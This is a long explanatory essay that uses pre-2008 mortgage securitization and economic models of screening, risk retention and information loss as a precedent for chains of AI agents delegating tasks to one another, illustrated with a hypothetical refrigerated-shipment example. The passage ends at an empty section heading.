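# Mortgage securitization before 2008 as a precedent for long chains of AI agents

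## How loans were sold on before 2008, and how AI agents hire other agents

Mortgage securitization means pooling home loans and selling investors claims on the pool's payments. In the United States it began in 1970 with loans that carried a government guarantee, and by the early 2000s banks and securities firms were also securitizing riskier loans without one. Lenders could make loans in order to sell them instead of holding them until borrowers repaid, a practice known as originate-to-distribute lending. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted in large numbers, investors who had never met the borrowers bore much of the loss. Economists have since debated how much selling the loans had made them worse.

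That argument is now relevant to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. An agent can hand part of a task to other agents, including ones run by other companies, and those can hand it on again. A delegation chain is a series of parties in which each gives all or part of a task to the next. Each party in it is a link, as is each party between a mortgage borrower and the investor who finally funds the loan. In either kind of chain, the party best placed to check something may have little to lose by not checking it.

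### One mortgage, from broker to investor

By 1998 lenders were already selling 64% of the mortgages they made, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. The growth came later in subprime lending, which means lending to people with poor credit histories. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) reports that the value of subprime securities issued was 46% of the value of subprime loans made in 2001, and about 75% in 2005 and 2006. The paper also details one deal involving 3,949 loans made in the second quarter of 2006 by New Century Financial, a Californian company and one of the largest subprime lenders. The loans were worth $881 million, or $223,221 each on average.

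A subprime loan in 2005 probably began with a mortgage broker. By a trade publication's count, brokers brought in 59.3% of subprime lending that year, and *The risk of relying on reputational capital* (Frankel, 2009), a study of New Century's collapse, faults Ashcraft and Schuermann for leaving brokers off their list of key players. The broker found the borrower, helped with the application and gathered the documents. Often nobody further along met the borrower, so the broker held most of the soft information, meaning judgments and context that are hard to record and check, such as an impression that an applicant's overtime pay will not last. The broker passed on mostly hard information, meaning facts that people can record as numbers and relay unchanged, such as a $20,000 down payment.

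Lenders came to rely more on hard information in the 1990s. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Subprime Lending*, lenders had previously assessed borrowers one at a time out of local offices, weighing a strength in one area, such as the value of the house, against a weakness in another. Computerized scoring made assessment faster and cheaper. The FICO score, the standard US consumer credit score, summarizes a person's credit record as a number from 300 to 850. US regulators' guidance from 2001 treated a score of 660 or below as one sign of a subprime borrower. The average score in New Century's pool was 626.

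The broker's fee came out of the closing costs, so the broker had already been paid and generally lost nothing if the borrower stopped paying a year later. Bitner (2010), a former subprime lender, told the Commission that selling loans on had multiplied the number of front-line originators with little or no financial interest in whether borrowers could pay.

New Century then decided whether to lend. This was when it could do screening, the costly work of finding out before making a deal whether the borrower is sound. Applicants routinely signed a form that let the lender check their income with the tax authority, so one way to screen them was to send in the form. Lenders sent in only a small percentage of these forms, which Frankel takes as a sign that they had little motive to look. If he is right, this was moral hazard, in which a party takes less care because its effort is hidden and others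 bear part of the loss.

Frankel reproduces indicative figures for what the lender earned in early 2006. A loan of $100 cost about $101.50 to fund and process, and sold for $102.50. Loans that went bad almost at once, and that the lender had to take back, cost another 20 cents. That left a profit of 80 cents, or roughly $1,800 on the average loan in the pool, which the lender earned by selling the loan. New Century gave the buyer the loan file and a set of contractual statements about the loan. A later default cost New Century money only if one of those statements proved false and the buyer made it take the loan back. The bankruptcy examiner found that the pay of the company's loan production executives depended solely on volume. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine* quotes a former fraud specialist at the company, who said that a good loan had once been "one that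 pays" and had become "one that could be sold".

The buyer was a subsidiary of Goldman Sachs, acting as securitizer. It could study the lender's finances and guidelines, hire a firm to read loan files, and refuse the loans that fell short, though for years such firms read only a small sample. So it knew less than New Century about any one borrower but a good deal more than the investors did. This gap allows adverse selection, in which the better-informed side sells the worse items and keeps the better ones. For example, a securitizer with a thousand loans might pool the five hundred it trusts least. The securitizer earned fees, plus any premium that investors paid over face value. It gave investors a prospectus that described the pool in averages and percentages and listed 26 of the lender's contractual statements. It also moved the loans into a separate legal trust, after which a default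 cost it nothing unless it had kept some of the securities. It still had a reputation to protect, but after going through New Century's records, Frankel concludes that reputation failed as an incentive. He finds it perplexing that firms that could see how little checking went on accepted the risk anyway.

Two rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, graded the securities. They applied published criteria to the pool's characteristics to estimate a range of losses, and did only limited checks of their own on the lender or the securitizer. Frankel cites a regulator's study which found that, until December 2006, the agencies did not adjust for how a lender's earlier loans had performed. The securitizer paid the agencies, which passed on a letter grade and stood to lose future business if it was wrong.

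Deutsche Bank was the trustee, holding the loans on the investors' behalf. Trustees in such deals earned modest administrative fees, and worked from monthly reports on the pool, which they passed on. They lost nothing directly when a borrower defaulted. A separate company, the servicer, collected the payments and took a yearly fee of 0.5% of the outstanding balance before investors received anything.

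The investors supplied the money and bore the defaults. They had the prospectus and the ratings, and many, such as pension funds, relied on an asset manager to choose securities for them. Ashcraft and Schuermann think much of the trouble started with these investors and their managers and spread back toward the borrower. The first managers to buy subprime securities probably did their own research. Others then saw their rivals earning more and bought too, with less research. Once buyers stopped checking the securitizer, the securitizer had less reason to check the lender. This account is an informed guess based on the parties' incentives, made in March 2008 while the crisis was still unfolding. It does not measure how much worse the loans became.

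### Pools, tranches and CDOs

The trust paid for the loans by issuing securities in tranches. A tranche is a slice of the pool's payments with a fixed place in the order for taking losses. The tranche that absorbs losses first is the first-loss piece. The table groups the 17 tranches of the New Century deal, using figures Ashcraft and Schuermann took from its prospectus.

| Tranches | Standard & Poor's rating | Share of pool | Pool losses at which the group starts to lose principal |
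|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 to A-2D | AAA | 79.35% | 20.65% |
| M-1 to M-3 | AA+ to AA- | 9.20% | 11.45% |
| M-4 to M-6 | A+ to A- | 4.90% | 6.55% |
| M-7 to M-9 | BBB+ to BBB- | 3.45% | 3.10% |
| B-1 and B-2 | BB+ and BB | 1.70% | 1.40% |
| X (first-loss piece) | none | 1.40% | 0% |

The M-8 tranche, for example, was worth $11 million and rated BBB. It would lose no principal until losses passed 3.90% of the pool, about $34 million, and would lose all of it once they reached 5.15%, about $45 million. Interest also provided some protection. Borrowers paid 8.30% on average at the start, while the trust's own costs were 6.19%, and the difference of 2.11 percentage points a year went first toward covering losses.

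Ashcraft and Schuermann used the pool's record up to August 2007 to project lifetime losses of 8.58%, or 17.16% if borrowers could no longer refinance. Without the interest cushion, losses of 8.58% would wipe out every tranche below M-5 and part of M-5 itself, which was rated A. Losses of 17.16% would reach M-1, the tranche directly below the AAA tranches.

Four-fifths of a pool of subprime loans could earn the highest rating because the order of payment makes many tranches far safer than the average loan behind them, as Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance*. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010), gives a simple numerical example based on their work. In it, 100 mortgages each have a 5% chance of default, and defaults are independent. The tenth tranche pays in full if nine or fewer mortgages default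 and pays nothing otherwise, so it has a 2.82% chance of failing.

Securitizers could then repeat this process with the tranches. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts that is cut into tranches, and many CDOs of this period held the middle tranches of mortgage deals. In the numerical example, a securitizer could combine the tenth tranche from each of 100 separate pools and slice the result in the same way. The new tenth tranche fails only if ten or more of the old ones do. On paper, the probability of that is about 0.05%, or one in 1,800, compared with one in twenty for the original assets.

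These failure rates depend heavily on the assumed chance that a borrower defaults. If the true chance is 6% rather than 5%, the original tenth tranche fails 7.8% of the time, and the one made from it about 25% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the borrowers' default rate therefore multiplies the second tranche's risk more than four hundredfold. Real mortgages also default together when house prices fall, which the example leaves out. Some securitizers went on to build CDOs from the tranches of other CDOs. *Macroeconomic Effects of Risk Retention Requirements* (2011), a study by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of US financial regulators set up after the crisis, notes that these structures made the chain between lender and investor longer and more complicated.

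### A shipment through four agents

The following imaginary transaction has about as many links. The owner of a small laboratory asks an AI assistant to ship $60,000 worth of reagents from Chicago to Denver by Friday, at 8 °C or below, for no more than $3,000. The owner mentions that the batch has already warmed up once and should now stay as cold as possible. The assistant gives the job to a sourcing agent, which compares freight services. The sourcing agent hires a broker agent to find a truck, and the broker agent hires a carrier's agent, which assigns a truck.

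The assistant has the whole conversation, but it passes on only an order with fields for route, weight, deadline, temperature limit and price ceiling. The remark about the earlier warming fits none of these fields, so it is left out. The assistant's operator, meaning the person or company that runs an AI agent and can own assets and be sued, earns a monthly subscription whatever state the reagents arrive in. The sourcing agent has the order and a list of brokers with their customer scores. It forwards the order, and its operator earns a commission when the booking goes through. The broker agent has the carriers' offers and passes on the addresses, deadline and temperature limit. Its operator keeps the difference between the price it quoted and the price the carrier accepts. The carrier's agent has access to the maintenance log, which shows that the truck's cooling unit failed last week, but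 it passes back only a confirmation and a price. Its operator collects the freight charge on delivery.

If the reagents spoil, the laboratory loses $60,000. The agents own nothing, so they have nothing to lose. What their operators lose depends on contracts and liability law. In this example, each operator has promised at most to refund its own fee. Unlike New Century, which sold a mortgage loan it had already made, the assistant hands over a job that nobody has done yet. The missing facts also lie at both ends of the chain, since the laboratory's owner knows about the cargo and the carrier knows about the truck.

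### What exists and what is still a proposal

Much of the infrastructure for such a transaction exists. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) lists the main protocols, the shared formats that let different companies' software work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to outside systems, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents find one another and coordinate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol holds an agent to limits its user has authorized, and Coinbase's x402 lets one program pay another directly. Visa and Mastercard have added services that confirm an agent's identity and its user's authorization. With these tools, the broker agent could find the carrier's agent, prove that it may spend the money, and pay.

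None of these protocols establishes whether the job was done properly. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out that a user can still be harmed when an agent with valid authorization makes a valid payment to an honest seller who delivers exactly what was ordered, because the agent may have ordered the wrong thing. A carrier that keeps the reagents at a steady 7 °C has met the order, but it may have ruined a batch that needed to be colder. They propose a clearing system in which the parties sign a checkable statement of the task, several independent checkers examine evidence of what happened, and payment becomes final only after a verdict. Both work for the company behind the proposal, so they have an interest in describing the gap as wide, though they do mention rival designs that also hold back payment until some check of the work has passed.

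Long chains of strangers' agents are also still partly a forecast. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero describe delegation in present systems as hard-coded and highly constrained. A coordinating agent hands pieces of a task to sub-agents in ways a developer has set in advance. They expect far more dealings between agents, and propose a framework in which a handover would transfer responsibility and authority along with the task. The protocols show that an agent can find and pay a stranger's agent, but not how often this happens or how many links such chains usually have.

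Mortgage lending has a long record of failure and attempted remedies, including requirements that sellers keep part of the risk and contracts that make them buy back misdescribed loans. The laboratory and the four operators can use that record to ask which causes of the lending failure could recur when agents hire agents, and which remedies could work there.

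## Models of why a lender who sells a loan screens it less

Economists were modelling this problem two decades before the crisis. In most of their models, the lender decides whether to check a borrower before lending by comparing what the check would cost with how much of the resulting saving the lender would keep.

### The screening condition

Suppose that a default on some loan would cause a loss of L. Screening costs c and lowers the chance of default from p₀ to p₁. A link that bears a share s of any loss has a reason to screen only if

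s × (p₀ − p₁) × L ≥ c.

Suppose that screening the borrower on a $200,000 mortgage costs $400 and cuts the chance of default from 10% to 6%, and that a default costs the loan's owner $80,000 after the house is sold. Screening then prevents $3,200 of losses on average. A lender that keeps the loan will screen, but one that sells it outright will not, because it would be spending $400 to save someone else $3,200. A lender that keeps the same percentage of every payment and every loss will screen only if that percentage is at least 12.5% ($400 ÷ $3,200). Keeping 5% is too little, because screening would save the lender only $160.

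These figures are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If the check cost $100, a share of 3.1% would be enough. If it cost $400 but lowered the chance of default by only one percentage point, the lender would need a 50% share. The model does show that a smaller share weakens the reason to screen, provided that the lender cares only about its own profit and nobody can see its effort. But it can't establish how many lenders were below the threshold in 2006, because that depends on what screening actually cost and how much it reduced defaults.

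The shares matter only because the buyer cannot watch the lender screen. A buyer who could watch would pay the $400 for the service, but otherwise the lender pays it out of its own margin. New Century made roughly $1,800 on an average loan, so a $400 check would have taken more than a fifth of that profit.

### Why anyone buys a loan that nobody screened

The early models were about banks that sold business loans. They covered monitoring, which means keeping watch on a borrower after making the loan, but the same arithmetic applies to screening. Pennacchi (1988), in *Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital*, assumes that a bank can raise a loan's return by monitoring it. Regulation and the cost of funding make the loan expensive to hold, so the bank would like to sell it. But the more of the loan it sells, the less it gains from monitoring. This moral hazard limits how much the bank can sell,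 and Pennacchi derives the contract between bank and buyer that best eases the limit.

By the end of the 1980s, outstanding sales of commercial and industrial loans had passed $250 billion, although a strict reading of this theory implies that there should have been almost no market for them. Gorton and Pennacchi (1995) point out in *Banks and Loan Sales* that a bank with nothing at risk will neither analyze its borrowers nor monitor them, and that for most of history nobody could sell bank loans. The market may have existed because banks kept part of each loan, or because they tacitly promised to take back loans that turned out worse than the buyer expected. Either arrangement would leave the bank with something to lose, even if the sale was final under the contract.

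Another, simpler answer is that buyers will take unscreened loans at a lower price. *Incentives and tranche retention in securitisation* (Fender and Mitchell, 2009) models a lender that sells everything. The lender does no screening, and investors, who understand its incentives, pay only what an unscreened pool is worth. In the mortgage example, investors would expect to lose $8,000 a loan instead of $4,800, so they would pay $3,200 less. The lender would save $400 on screening, leaving it $2,800 worse off than if it had screened and could prove it.

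That gives the lender itself a motive to keep a stake. But selling brings in cash early, which lets the lender make new loans. On a loan of this size, $2,800 is about 1.5% of the price, so if early cash is worth more than that to the lender, it will sell the whole loan unscreened rather than keep it. Fender and Mitchell add that some of the benefits of selling are private. A sale can free up capital that regulators would otherwise require the lender to hold, and it can bring profits forward into the year that determines managers' bonuses. A lender with strong enough motives of this kind will keep too little or nothing, which Fender and Mitchell see as a possible case for regulation.

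In these models, buyers cannot observe the lender's effort, but they know what effort its incentives will produce and pay accordingly. This fits badly with 2008. Investors who had allowed for almost no screening would still have lost money in the slump, but the lack of screening would not have surprised them. The models can therefore explain why lenders stopped checking, but not, on their own, why investors paid as though lenders still checked. Ashcraft and Schuermann's account of asset managers copying their rivals would explain this, but it relies on buyers making mistakes, and the screening condition assumes that buyers make none.

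In Fender and Mitchell's model, the lender also sells only once. A lender that hopes to sell to the same investors again next year has a reputation to protect, and may screen for that reason alone. In a model by Winton and Yerramilli, buyers judge a bank by its record of defaults, which is a noisy measure of how well it monitored in the past. Banks with better reputations monitor at least as much as others, and can generally keep less of each loan. Reputation is the weakest incentive to monitor in a boom, when a bank can make a lot of money at once by meeting the jump in demand for loans without monitoring. A bank with a poor reputation has little to lose by doing so. Frankel's finding that reputation failed at New Century is consistent with this.

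### Where the stake comes from, and how many links can have one

*Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997) models what it takes to give a monitor its stake. A firm needs money for a project that will either succeed or fail. The owner can slack off for private benefit, which makes success less likely. A monitor can spend c to rule out the most tempting kind of slacking, but nobody else can tell whether it has done so. All parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses, and all have limited liability, so none can end up with less than nothing.

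The monitor does its job only if it earns at least c ÷ Δp more from success than from failure, where c is the cost of monitoring and Δp is how much monitoring raises the chance of success. For the mortgage, this minimum is $400 ÷ 0.04, or $10,000. That is 12.5% of the $80,000 at risk, so this is the screening condition in another form.

Limited liability makes this expensive. A monitor with no money cannot pay a $10,000 penalty when a borrower defaults, so the $10,000 has to be a reward for repayment. After screening, the borrower repays 94% of the time, so the reward is worth $9,400 on average, which is $9,000 more than the $400 cost of screening. In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, competition removes most of this surplus by making monitors put their own money into the projects they watch. A monitor without capital therefore cannot be credible. A mortgage broker that arranged 20 such loans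 a month and had to buy its stake in each would need about $180,000 a month.

Holmstrom and Tirole assume that all of a monitor's projects succeed or fail together. They know this is unrealistic, but they assume it because a monitor whose projects were independent enough would need no capital of its own. If 1,000 mortgages default independently, about 60 will default if the lender screened them and about 100 if it did not. Chance will rarely close that gap, so the number of defaults would reveal whether the lender had screened. But mortgages do not default independently when house prices fall, so the lender still needs capital of its own.

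The minimum stakes of several links also add up. In the model, the firm needs a minimum stake to behave well, the monitor needs one to monitor, and outside investors can have only what remains. In a lending chain, the same condition applies to each link that has something to check. Link i needs a share sᵢ of at least cᵢ ÷ (Δpᵢ × L), where Δpᵢ is how much its own check reduces the chance of default. The shares of all the links, including investors, sum to one.

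Suppose the broker's check is the one above, which the broker will make only if it bears at least 12.5% of the losses. The lender can make a second check that costs $800 and cuts the chance of default by a further two percentage points, saving $1,600, so it must bear at least 50%. The securitizer can have someone reread the file for $600, which cuts the chance by another point and saves $800, so it must bear at least 75%. Each check saves more than it costs, and all three together would save $5,600 for $1,800. But the required shares sum to 137.5%, so no division of the losses will get all three done. Holmstrom had earlier proved a general result of this kind for teams whose members split everything they produce.

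A long chain can fail even when only one check is needed. Suppose the check costs $400 and is worth $3,200 to ten links together. If they divide the loss equally, the check is worth only $320 to each link, so none will make it. An unequal division solves this version of the problem if one link, preferably the one that can check most cheaply, bears at least 12.5% of the loss and the others share the rest.

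### An equal slice or the first losses

A lender that keeps 5% of a pool can keep either 5% of every loan or a first-loss piece of the same size, which bears a much larger share of the most likely losses. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 of the mortgages above, worth $200 million in total. Either stake is then $10 million, and screening the whole pool costs $400,000. In normal times, 6% of the loans default with screening and 10% without. In a slump, the rates are 16% and 20%.

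| | Pool losses with screening | Pool losses without screening | Saving to holder of equal 5% slice | Saving to holder of 5% first-loss piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | $4.8 million (2.4%) | $8 million (4%) | $160,000 | $3.2 million |
| Slump | $12.8 million (6.4%) | $16 million (8%) | $160,000 | $0 |

A lender that keeps the equal slice never recovers the $400,000 cost of screening. In normal times, a lender that keeps the first-loss piece saves eight times that amount by screening, because it bears every dollar of loss up to $10 million. In a slump, losses exceed $10 million whether or not the lender screened, so the piece becomes worthless either way and screening saves the lender nothing.

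The lender has to decide whether to screen before it knows if a slump is coming. If it puts the chance of a slump at q, the 5% first-loss piece gives it a reason to screen as long as (1 − q) × $3.2 million is at least $400,000, which means q can be no more than 87.5%. On these numbers, the piece fails to encourage screening only if the lender is nearly sure of a slump. The thickness of the piece can matter more than the forecast. A first-loss piece of 1.4%, like the one in the New Century deal, would be wiped out even in normal times if interest provided no cushion. A 6.6% piece would justify screening even if a slump were certain.

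Fender and Mitchell are more pessimistic about thin first-loss pieces. In their model, the lender chooses how hard to screen, not just whether to screen. Borrowers are good or bad, and harder screening leaves fewer bad ones in the pool. In the baseline example, 60% of borrowers are good, and good times and a slump are equally likely. In good times, no good borrowers and only 5% of bad ones default, so screening hardly matters. In a slump, 5% of good borrowers and all bad ones default.

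With these numbers, 95% of the benefit of screening comes in the slump. A lender whose first-loss piece would be wiped out in a slump considers only the other 5%. Even if that piece is 15% of the pool, the lender screens only as hard as it would with an equal slice of 5%, so any larger equal slice would make it screen harder. Holding the tranche that absorbs the next layer of losses can make the lender screen harder than either, because that tranche's value may still depend on the lender's effort when the slump comes.

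If the first-loss piece is thick enough to survive a slump, the lender screens exactly as hard as if it had kept every loan. An equal slice of less than the whole pool never achieves this. In the baseline, a piece of 5% or less never survives a slump, and only a piece of at least 43% is sure to survive one however little the lender screens. Fender and Mitchell call the first-loss piece a "fair weather" device. The piece has to be thicker when screening is more valuable in a downturn.

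How far this applies to mortgages depends partly on how much a pool loses in a slump. In the baseline example, an unscreened pool loses 43% of its value, whereas Ashcraft and Schuermann's worst projection for the New Century pool was a loss of 17.16%. If screening makes the same difference in good times and bad, as in the table, an equal slice would have to be 50% of the pool to beat even a first-loss piece that a slump wipes out. The ranking of the two therefore depends on how much more screening matters in a slump, which has to be estimated from data on borrowers.

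Results are a poor guide to a lender's effort when they also depend on the economy. In the table, a lender that screens carefully in a slump has a default rate of 16%, while one that does no screening in good times has a rate of 10%. A contract that pays by results will reward the wrong lender. The parties might avoid this by comparing each lender with others in the same year, or by tying payment to a house price index. Fender and Mitchell rule that out by assuming nobody can prove in court which state the economy was in. This looks like a strong assumption for mortgages.

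A lender that keeps a stake in the loans it sells may be able to sell that stake later or insure itself against the losses, and then the stake no longer gives it a reason to screen borrowers carefully. A promise to buy back bad loans acts much like a stake that takes the first losses, but it depends on the lender having enough money to keep the promise.

### Paying the lender later

The stakes described so far differ in size and in the order in which they take losses. In *Optimal securitization with moral hazard*, Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2012) find that the timing of the lender's payment matters most. Bad loans tend to default sooner than good ones, so investors who wait before paying can learn something about how carefully the lender screened. But waiting is costly because the lender could use the cash to make new loans.

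The paper's 2009 draft, *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard*, sets out the derivation. A lender originates N mortgages and either screens all of them, at a total cost of C, or screens none. Each mortgage defaults independently at a constant yearly rate, λL with screening and the higher λH without it. The lender has limited liability and is more impatient than the investors. Payments can follow any schedule that depends on when defaults happen, and the problem is to find the cheapest schedule that makes the lender screen.

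The answer is a single payment. Investors take over the whole pool at once. If no loan defaults during a waiting period, they pay the lender a lump sum at the end of it, and if even one loan defaults, they pay nothing. If the lender is to clear a profit of a after paying for screening, the waiting period is

t₀ = ln((a + C) ÷ a) ÷ (N × (λH − λL)).

Suppose a pool has 100 loans, screening costs $400 per loan, and the yearly default rate is 0.5% with screening and 2% without. Investors reimburse the money lent immediately, which an extension of the model allows. If the lender is to make a $10,000 profit on the pool and discounts the future at 6% a year, the formulas give a wait of about 13 months and a payment of about $91,000. A lender that screened has a 58% chance of receiving the payment. That chance is worth $50,000 today, or $10,000 after the cost of screening. A lender that didn't screen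 has a 12% chance, also worth about $10,000. Skipping screening therefore gains the lender nothing, so there is no reason to make it wait longer.

The waiting period can be short because the loans are pooled. Over one year, a single screened loan has a 99.5% chance of not defaulting and an unscreened one a 98% chance, so investors learn almost nothing about screening from one loan that hasn't defaulted. The chance that none of 100 loans defaults in that year is 61% if the lender screened them and 14% if it did not. Using parameter values they consider reasonable, Hartman-Glaser and colleagues calculate a wait of about a year for mortgages that may last thirty years.

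This contract also avoids the problem of dividing the loss. In the example, the first default costs the lender $91,000, more than the $80,000 that the default destroys. The investors keep the difference, so they are better off if exactly one loan defaults. That does no harm in the model, where investors can only wait, but it could in a chain where they, or a servicer working for them, could influence whether borrowers kept paying.

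The contract does not work when applied literally to a subprime pool. New Century's pool had 3,949 loans. With the same default rates and the same ratio of profit to screening costs, the formula gives a wait of ten days, before most borrowers would have had a payment due. If a slump makes at least one early default almost certain, the lender expects to get nothing whatever it does, and a thin first-loss piece has the same problem. The underlying idea is more robust, and lenders such as New Century already worked under a crude form of it, since they had to take back loans that went bad almost at once.

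The draft and the published paper differ in tone on how this contract compares with the older kinds of stake. The draft finds that keeping an equal slice is very inefficient, and that in some cases no equal slice both makes the lender screen and leaves the deal profitable. A first-loss piece comes much closer to the best contract. In a case that the draft singles out as a substantial gain, the best contract beats a first-loss piece by a little over 0.12% of the lender's value. The draft still warns that forcing lenders to keep a first-loss piece may destroy the benefits of securitization, and says any such piece should be short-lived. The published abstract says only that a first-loss piece can closely approximate the best contract, which seems the better reading of such a small gap.

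### When a longer chain helps

*Asymmetric Information and Intermediation Chains* (Glode and Opp, 2016) shows that adding links can improve trade, whereas in the models above each added link does harm. In its model, a seller does not know how much a buyer is willing to pay and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. To get a good price, the seller asks for more than some buyers will pay, so some sales that would have benefited both sides do not happen.

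In their example, an asset is worth $40 to the seller. Its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $200, and only the buyer knows the exact figure. The seller does best by asking $120. One time in five, the buyer values the asset at less than that and refuses, so the seller keeps it.

Now suppose the seller and buyer trade through an intermediary who knows only whether the buyer's value is above or below $150. If the seller asks for $100, the intermediary always accepts. If the seller asks for $150, the intermediary accepts half the time, which makes the offer worth $95 to the seller on average. So the seller asks for $100. The intermediary then resells at $150 when the buyer's value is in the upper half and at $100 when it is in the lower half, because higher prices would lose too many sales. The buyer now always gets the asset, and the total gain from trade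 rises from $96 to $110.

Intermediaries help because no trader knows much more than the one before. The more accurately a seller can guess the buyer's limit, the more sales the seller loses by asking a bit more. In this example, direct trade is certain to succeed only if the asset is worth nothing to the seller. With one intermediary, trade always succeeds if the asset is worth up to $50 to the seller, and with two, up to about $67. Glode, Opp and Zhang (2019) show in *On the efficiency of long intermediation chains* that a long enough chain can make trade efficient in almost every case where some set of trading rules could.

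In the example, the intermediary earns $25 on average, while the seller's gain falls from $64 to $60 and the buyer's from $32 to $25. The seller and buyer would both rather deal directly, so they use the intermediary only if it pays them in advance for their business, as financial firms often do. A badly placed intermediary can also make trade worse, because two traders in a row may then each ask too high a price.

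Some evidence suggests that real chains behave this way. Glode and Opp cite research finding that municipal bonds with low or no credit ratings, for which hidden information probably matters more, pass through longer chains of dealers. They also cite a study of privately issued mortgage securities, which passed through 1.76 dealers on average and as many as ten. *Reducible Intermediation Chains* (An, Song and Zhang, 2016) estimates that about three-quarters of dealer chains in corporate bonds help buyers and sellers find each other, but that the rest exist because dealers want a share of the profit.

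Glode and Opp's result is compatible with the screening condition because their model assumes that the asset's quality is fixed and that intermediaries get their information without effort. That roughly describes dealers trading a finished mortgage security, but a broker can affect a loan's quality by choosing whether to call the applicant's employer. Adding intermediaries between lender and investor could therefore make the loan easier to sell while leaving nobody with the 12.5% of the loss that would make the call worthwhile.

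## Studies of the information lost between loan officer and investor

A broker who calls the applicant's employer may learn that the applicant's overtime is about to end. The application form has a box for income but none for this, and an investor would have no way to check it. A careful broker's loans therefore sell for the same price as a careless broker's loans with the same figures on the form, and the careful broker may eventually stop calling. An investor can lack a fact because somebody knew it and did not pass it on, or because nobody found it out. A better form could preserve what a broker learned, but it can't supply information that nobody collected.

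### Why people stop looking for what they cannot prove

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2000) gives the best-known account of why such calls stop, although it deals with decisions inside a single firm. In its example, a loan officer in Little Rock has come to believe that the president of a small company is honest and prudent, which nobody else can directly verify. If the officer runs his own bank, he can lend on that belief. If he works for a large bank, someone above him may decide that prospects look better in Tulsa and cut the money available to Little Rock. The officer cannot persuade his superiors otherwise, because every officer wants more money to lend and would praise his own borrowers whatever he had found. Since he can foresee that his research may be wasted, he does less of it.

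Stein's model has two offices with two projects each, and every project is equally likely to be good or bad. An officer who has money for two projects and knows that only one is good puts all the money into that one. The chief executive also does research, and if it reveals that one office has two good projects, that office gets the whole budget. The other officer's information is then useless. Let Δ be the value of being informed to an officer who runs his own bank, and q the probability that the chief executive's research succeeds. In the large bank, that value falls to (1 − q/4) × Δ, a loss of at most a quarter.

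With hard information, the result reverses. An officer who can prove that his projects are good wins a larger budget, and he can keep quiet if they turn out to be bad. With Stein's illustrative returns, being informed is worth 0.02 to an independent officer. In a large bank, it is worth 0.015 to an officer who can prove nothing and whose chief executive's research always succeeds, and more than 0.27 to an officer who can prove everything he finds.

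So staff in a large organization need not become lazy, and may instead work very hard at producing documents. With the same numbers, an officer would choose research he can document over research he can't, even if this cut his chance of learning anything by 90%. The bank can lose from this choice, because most of the extra budget he wins is taken from a colleague. Stein expects such firms to produce many well-documented reports that contain little useful information.

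This does not obviously apply to mortgages, which Stein uses as his example of lending that relies on hard information, because the lender can decide mainly from documents such as tax returns. On that view, a long chain should suit mortgages well. The argument about lost information is stronger for subprime borrowers, whose records leave more room for doubt, and especially for low-documentation loans, which lenders granted with little proof of income or assets. Without a tax return, somebody has to judge whether the stated income is plausible.

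### What happens when someone in another office decides

Stein cites a survey in which large banks approved small-business loans mostly on standard financial criteria, while small banks relied more on their impression of the borrower's character. But large and small banks may attract different borrowers. Liberti and Mian's *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (2008) avoided this problem by studying a single bank. It used the 1998 credit files of all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina. The clients were large firms, each with annual sales above $50 million, and their average credit line was $16.6 million.

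Loan officers collected audited figures on every client, such as profits and debts, which the bank combined into an objective index. They also visited each firm, interviewed its managers and graded it from 1 to 7 on 18 qualities, such as professionalism and the ability to act decisively. The bank combined these grades into a subjective index. Officers approved about 27% of the loans themselves. The rest went to one of four higher levels, and the officer handling each loan knew which level before starting the research.

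The grades show that putting something into numbers does not make it hard information. An officer can report a 5 for professionalism up the hierarchy as easily as a profit figure, and the bank had written definitions of each grade. But an auditor has checked the profit figure, while a manager who wanted to check the 5 would have to visit the firm and might still disagree with the officer.

When officers at the bottom two levels made the final decision, the objective index had almost no effect on the size of the credit line once Liberti and Mian controlled for the subjective index, perhaps because local officers had already factored the firm's accounts into their subjective grades. When officers at the top three levels decided, the objective index mattered much more and the subjective index much less. If one firm's objective score is a tenth of a standard deviation above another's, sending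 both firms to the upper levels raises the first firm's credit line by about 8% relative to the other's. If the first firm's advantage is in the subjective score instead, sending both up lowers its credit line by about 7% relative to the other's.

Larger firms and more complicated loans usually went to higher levels, and such firms' accounts might be more informative. Liberti and Mian therefore compared firms with the same loan officer and controlled for all 19 variables in the bank's rules for assigning loans. Fairly similar firms can still end up at different levels because the rules include sharp cut-offs. The results hardly changed.

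Location seems to matter more than rank. The shift happened abruptly between the second and third levels. Second-level managers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and managers at the top two levels never did. Third-level managers approved 17 loans in the officer's branch and 37 elsewhere. Among these 54 loans, managers who worked elsewhere gave the grades much less weight, but the sample is too small for the usual controls. Managers at the upper levels also gave more weight to grades from officers with at least seven years at the bank, though this result disappears if the cutoff is the median of six years.

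This pattern fits a failure of communication better than a failure of effort. A manager learns how strictly an officer grades by seeing that officer every day, which a manager in another city can't do. But Liberti and Mian cannot rule out that officers also worked less hard on grades for distant managers. The bank required all the grades in every file, so careless officers couldn't be identified by missing grades, and a careless 5 looks the same as a careful one. An earlier study by Liberti did find that officers with more authority put more effort into collecting soft information.

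The files also don't show that the distant managers made worse decisions. Liberti and Mian found that loans approved at high and low levels of the bank did not differ systematically in later defaults or in the borrowers' later profits. They put little weight on this because Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, and defaults then were a poor measure of how risky a firm had looked in 1998.

### The same credit score, nine years apart

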